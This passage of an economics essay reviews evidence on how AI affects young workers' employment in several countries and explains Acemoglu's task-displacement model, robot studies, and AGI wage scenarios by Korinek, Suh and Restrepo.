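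It is much less clear how much of this AI caused. Young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell about 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the gap to about 9 points and leaves it only marginally significant. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate occupations, or AI may have hurt them because they rely on the kind of knowledge that people learn from books, which is what chatbots are best at. The two groups had also moved apart at times before ChatGPT, particularly in the pandemic, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP firms do. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that their estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of method when they allow for changes in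 each firm's overall hiring. They present the figures as a description and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

The pattern is similar in France. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of October 2026, that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since the end of 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from total employment at other firms.

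The best evidence against blaming AI comes from Denmark, where researchers can see which firms and workers actually use it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including teachers, journalists, lawyers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how earnings and hours changed for users and non-users after chatbots arrived. The average difference was close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. In the survey, 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job, as Sala-i-Martín hopes to do once he is free of marking. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more at firms that encouraged chatbot use than at firms that did not.

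That last result is a reason to hesitate before attributing the American decline to AI. But the Danish records stop in December 2024, when the models were far weaker than those of 2026. A comparison between firms also misses anything that affects both groups. A firm that hasn't adopted AI might stop recruiting juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, or it might shrink because a rival that uses AI has taken its customers.

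Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked directly at unemployment, using the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree, even when they counted those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This is compatible with the payroll data, because a would-be programmer who takes a job in a shop counts as employed. The household survey also includes far fewer new graduates than the millions of payslips do, so it could miss a modest rise.

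Employment in Spain reached a record 22.46 million at the end of 2025, and unemployment was below 10 percent for the first time since early 2008, according to *Inteligencia artificial y mercado de trabajo en España* (2026), a study from the research foundation Funcas. More than 30 percent of Spanish workers are in occupations highly exposed to AI, and these occupations have grown faster than average since 2022, according to a September report by BBVA Research and the economics institute Fedea, covered in DiarioSabemos' *La IA no destruye empleo en España por ahora* (2026). This growth is evidence against large job losses from AI so far, but it doesn't show that AI created the jobs, since employers in a booming economy could have hired even more people without it.

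Doménech (2026), in *IA y empleo, ¿señales tempranas de ajuste?*, reports that programming and IT consultancy lost 23,400 workers in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Programming and IT consultancy, telecommunications and information services together shrank by 6.4 percent. These losses are too small to show in the national total, and a single year's decline in one sector could have other causes, but one would expect AI's effects to appear here first.

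The Funcas study also projects that AI will destroy between 1.7 and 2.3 million Spanish jobs over ten years, or roughly 8 to 10 percent of current employment, not counting the jobs it creates. Like the Oxford estimate, this projection starts from how exposed each occupation is, so it depends heavily on how firms respond. Juan Gabriel Rodríguez, an economist at the Complutense University of Madrid, says in "la Caixa" Foundation's *We don't know whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates* (2026) that experts have not agreed on the net number. He also says automation has widened wage inequality in Spain over the past two decades, and he expects most of the medium-skilled workers it displaces to compete for low-paid jobs, pushing those wages down further.

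## Acemoglu's objection: new work does not appear automatically

Rodríguez fears that displaced workers will crowd into low-paid jobs. Economists often analyze this problem with a model by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, and Pascual Restrepo, now at Yale. Acemoglu accepts that new work followed the machines of the past, but he argues that markets do not guarantee enough of it and that the United States has had too little for decades. He is arguing against a widespread view, not against Sala-i-Martín in particular.

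### How automation can lower the average wage

Producing a country's output takes a great many tasks. People do some of them and machines do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, every task receives an equal slice of total spending, so the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) equals the fraction of tasks that people do. If that fraction is *s*, then

wage = *s* × output per worker.

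Automation changes both terms. Machines take over tasks that people did, which lowers *s* and the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, which raises output and incomes, and people spend part of the extra income on things that still take labour to make. This productivity effect raises output per worker. New tasks that people do better than machines may also appear, as programming did after computers were invented. These tasks raise *s* again, which is the reinstatement effect.

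Suppose output per worker is 100,000 euros a year and *s* is 0.60, so the average wage is 60,000. Then machines take over a tenth of the human tasks and *s* falls to 0.54. Output per worker now has to rise by more than 11 percent (0.60 / 0.54 = 1.11), or wages will fall.

| Rise in output per worker | Average wage (before: 60,000) | Income of machine owners, per worker (before: 40,000) |
|---|---|---|
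| 0% | 54,000 | 46,000 |
| 5% | 56,700 | 48,300 |
| 11.1% | 60,000 | 51,100 |
| 20% | 64,800 | 55,200 |

Everyone may still have a job in all four rows, because wages in the model adjust until employers want to hire everyone looking for work. So the objection is as much about pay and its distribution as about unemployment. Unemployment follows if wages cannot fall far enough, for instance because of a minimum wage. Some people will also stop working rather than accept the lower wage.

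The rise in output depends on how much cheaper the machines are than workers. With a fixed stock of machines, if they do these tasks for 20 percent less than workers, output rises by little more than 1 percent and wages fall by about 9 percent. To keep wages level, the machines would have to do the tasks for about a sixth of what workers cost. A machine that saves a little can therefore be worse for workers than one that saves a lot. In *Rehacer el mundo pos-COVID*, an essay for the IMF's magazine, Acemoglu (2021) gives self-service checkouts and automated customer service as examples of automation that adds little to productivity.

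This result depends heavily on the fixed stock of machines. If high profits lead investors to build more machines until the return on them falls to its original level, wages in this simple model end up higher than before, because the gain from cheaper production then goes to workers. Similarly, in Allen's account of British wages, workers gained only once enough capital had accumulated, though that can take most of a working life.

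### Robots in American towns

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for these effects in 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and from how quickly the same industries had adopted robots in Europe. An area full of car plants therefore counted as highly exposed regardless of how many robots its own plants bought. They could not just compare areas with many robots to areas with few, because firms may buy robots when local business is booming or when it is in trouble.

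Acemoglu and Restrepo's final estimate was that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. If about 60 percent of people have jobs, a thousand workers correspond to some 1,670 people, and 0.2 percent of those is 3.3 jobs lost nationally per robot. In the areas that adopted the robots, each replaced about 6.6 jobs, according to MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?*. The national loss is smaller because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods.

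The areas most exposed to robots were not already following different trends before 1990, and imports from China and Mexico do not explain the result. But carmakers had 38 percent of the robots, so the estimates depend heavily on the area around Detroit, which had other problems. The national estimate is also less certain than the local one, because comparing areas cannot reveal a benefit that all of them share. The two economists had to calculate that benefit with a model. The total effect was modest: American firms added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, which implies a fall of about 0.2 percentage points in the employed share of the population.

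Studies of other countries found smaller losses or none. Graetz and Michaels, as Domenech reported, saw no fall in total employment across 17 countries. In Germany, which uses far more robots per worker than the United States, Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that new jobs in services made up for those lost in manufacturing. *Robots and Firms* (2021), by Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised output by 20 to 25 percent within four years and employed about 10 percent more people. But labour's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, and competitors without robots lost jobs. The Spanish result fits Sala-i-Martín's optimism about the number of jobs, at least in the firms that adopted robots. It also fits Acemoglu's concern about the labour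 share.

### New work before and after the 1980s

Robots are only one kind of automation. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) tried to measure displacement and reinstatement across the American economy. They took the change in each industry's labour share and subtracted the part that wages and the cost of capital could explain. They counted any remaining fall as displacement and any remaining rise as reinstatement.

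Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced labour demand by a little under 0.5 percent a year, and reinstatement raised it by nearly the same amount. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to about 0.7 percent a year and reinstatement fell to about 0.35. Over thirty years the difference adds up to roughly 10 percent, as much as the fall from 0.60 to 0.54 in the example. Productivity grew by far more than the 11 percent needed to offset this, so the average wage still rose, but more slowly than before. Acemoglu notes in the IMF essay that the real wages of less skilled Americans fell.

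The evidence that wage growth slowed is much stronger than the evidence for why it slowed, because this method counts as displacement whatever the other factors fail to explain. If unions lose members or a few large firms gain the power to raise prices, the labour share can fall without any machine taking over a task, and the method would still count the fall as displacement.

*New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence for Sala-i-Martín's side. It compares the job titles that the US Census Bureau recorded in each decade and estimates that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940, such as servicing wind turbines. Some new titles are only finer divisions of old work, as when a surgeon becomes a specialist in children's blood vessels, but relabelling probably does not account for most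 of them.

Autor and his co-authors also found that up to 1980 much of the new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. They found that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly in the past four decades than in the four before. So new work kept appearing, as Sala-i-Martín would expect, but after 1980 less of it suited someone who had lost a job on an assembly line.

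### What Acemoglu expects from AI

Acemoglu doubts that AI will add much to productivity. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a 2025 journal article, he estimated that AI could affect about a fifth of the tasks in the American economy, and that firms would find it profitable to use it for a little under a quarter of those within ten years. He estimated that using AI would cut the cost of these tasks by about 15 percent. Multiplying the three figures (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15) gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the whole decade.

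If output per worker rises by only 0.7 percent, even a small fall in *s*, from 0.600 to below 0.596, would lower wages. Someone can therefore think AI is overrated and still consistently worry that it will reduce pay.

He mainly argues that the outcome depends on choices. In the IMF essay, Acemoglu argued that firms automate more than is good for society. Employers do not bear the harm to society when they destroy good jobs, and most of the world's spending on AI comes from a handful of technology companies whose business is replacing people with algorithms. American taxes also encourage automation, at over 25 percent on labour and under 5 percent on equipment and software. Suppose a worker costs 100 dollars before tax and a machine that does the same work costs 110. With taxes of 25 and 5 percent, the firm pays 125 for the worker and 115.50 for the machine, so it buys the machine even though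 the worker is cheaper before tax.

Acemoglu wants governments to even out these taxes and subsidise research into technology that makes workers more useful, such as tools that help nurses offer more services or teachers adapt lessons to each pupil. He cites renewable energy as a precedent, since it became competitive after modest public subsidies. The example is encouraging, but a regulator would find it much harder to tell an AI that assists bookkeepers from one that will replace them than to tell a wind farm from a coal plant, because the same program often does both.

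Sala-i-Martín's speakers' bureau also advertises an AI that complements human work. The difference is that Acemoglu does not expect firms to choose it unprompted.

Acemoglu has partly revised his view of the technology. In July 2026 he told the journalist Benjamin Guggenheim (*AI & Tech Brief*, 2026) that the acceleration in late 2025 and early 2026 had surprised him. He thought AI agents had become much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. He still found it unrealistic that AI would do 40 or 50 percent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a forecast he attributed to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. (In May 2025 Amodei had warned about office jobs, over a period of up to five years.) But Acemoglu was sure that AI would be capable of doing a tenth of tasks or jobs within ten years, and he said the disruption would be huge.

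Guggenheim summarised this as a likely 10 percent job displacement, which goes further than Acemoglu's own words. Even so, 10 percent is about twice the share of tasks in Acemoglu's earlier calculation. If the saving per task stayed the same, the productivity gain would also double, to about 1.5 percent in ten years, which is still very little. Acemoglu did not give a new productivity figure.

### When machines can do the new work too

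Acemoglu worries that too few new human tasks will appear. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens if none do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks, such as reading a sentence or judging whether an answer is good enough, and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. As computers improve, machines can do more of these tasks.

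Wages in this model stay high as long as labour is scarce, that is, while there are fewer workers per human task than machines per automated task. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this lasts until machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks. In one example with that ratio, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon drop by about 85 percent. Workers could not have predicted the drop from years of rising wages, much as people in Victorian England could not have predicted the car from the growing number of horses.

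| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | One percent of the remaining tasks more each year | Rise with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | Everything, after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Full automation in 5 years | Everything, after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large part of all tasks within a few years, but never everything | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

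The 5 and 20 years come from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so the table illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast. In both cases of full automation, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year. A collapse means that a worker earns only what an equivalent amount of capital earns. People who own machines become very rich, unlike those who have only their labour.

New jobs do not keep wages from falling here. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job is a new combination of old basic tasks. Writing instructions for AI systems, for example, became an occupation only recently, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and trying again, all of which people did before. If machines can do every basic task, they can do a new job as soon as someone invents it, so there is no reinstatement effect.

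In this case, Sala-i-Martín's third premise, that AI takes over tasks but seldom whole jobs, fails. His second premise, that wants grow with income, may still hold, but machines meet the extra demand. Workers displaced in the past did find new work, but they found it because the new jobs included something only people could do.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that AI can do all work but is less pessimistic about long-run wages. Computing power is never free, so a person who does a job saves some of it for other uses, and employers competing for workers pay them what that saving is worth. He concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI. But they could not exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker, while total computing power would keep growing, so the labour share would tend to zero. By the formula above, a labour share of 1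 percent would still allow today's wages if output per worker rose sixtyfold. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages recover similarly when AI speeds up research as well as production, but scarce land or minerals could hold them down again.

### The case for Sala-i-Martín

The best reply on his side is that machines may never do all work, because customers will want a person for some of it. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. If there is enough of it, labour stays scarce and wages keep rising even when full automation is technically possible. As a rough calculation, if households spent 20 percent of their income on services that only people supply, and all of that money went to the workers, the labour share could not fall below 0.20. If it fell to that level from 0.60, output per worker would have to triple to keep wages the same.

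Restrepo doubts that the preference for people would survive a large difference in quality. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. This is persuasive about medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so where customers are paying for the person. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still watch human tournaments, though few players make a good living from them.

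Governments could also reserve work for people by law. The columnist in Ara suggests requiring human supervisors in sectors that do not compete with foreign firms, and topping up low wages so that everyone who works has a decent income. Such rules could become expensive. Korinek and Suh calculate that holding automation to the pace that is best for wages reduces output only a little at first, but eventually means losing almost all of the output the economy could have had.

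Philippe Aghion defends a position close to Sala-i-Martín's without assuming that people will prefer human service. He shared the 2025 Nobel prize for work on creative destruction, the process in which new products and firms drive out old ones. Vazquez (2026) reports in *¿La IA te dejará sin empleo?* that Aghion called himself an "optimista cauto" (cautious optimist) on 16 June 2026 at the Cercle d'Economia, a business forum in Barcelona. He saw no general damage to employment so far, which agrees with the payroll data, but he thought administrative jobs were more exposed.

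Aghion expected AI to add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth for ten years, or about 10 percent in total. That is some fifteen times Acemoglu's 2025 estimate, and it would offset a fall in *s* from 0.60 to just above 0.54. But Aghion also compared AI to a horse that can take its rider very far or into a wall, and warned that it may destroy jobs before it creates new ones. His optimism depends on good schools, help for displaced workers and competition rules that let new firms challenge the large ones. The two laureates therefore disagree more about how useful AI is than about whether workers need protection.

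Four weeks later, on 13 July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, issued *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Acemoglu signed it, and Korinek and Erik Brynjolfsson were among its organisers. The signatories wrote that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They named "large-scale job displacement" among the risks, according to Fortune's *Almost 200 economists warn of AI driven job displacement* (2026), and large gains in living standards among the opportunities. They did not predict mass unemployment, but they wanted governments and companies to prepare for job losses before the evidence is conclusive. Korinek's reason was that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

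Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, also signed, so some of those asking for help with the transition were also helping to cause it. Signatories did not have to agree on how many jobs would be lost. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed but told Guggenheim that the statement was too weak because it set no principle for governments to follow. He wanted companies to design AI to assist workers instead of replacing them.
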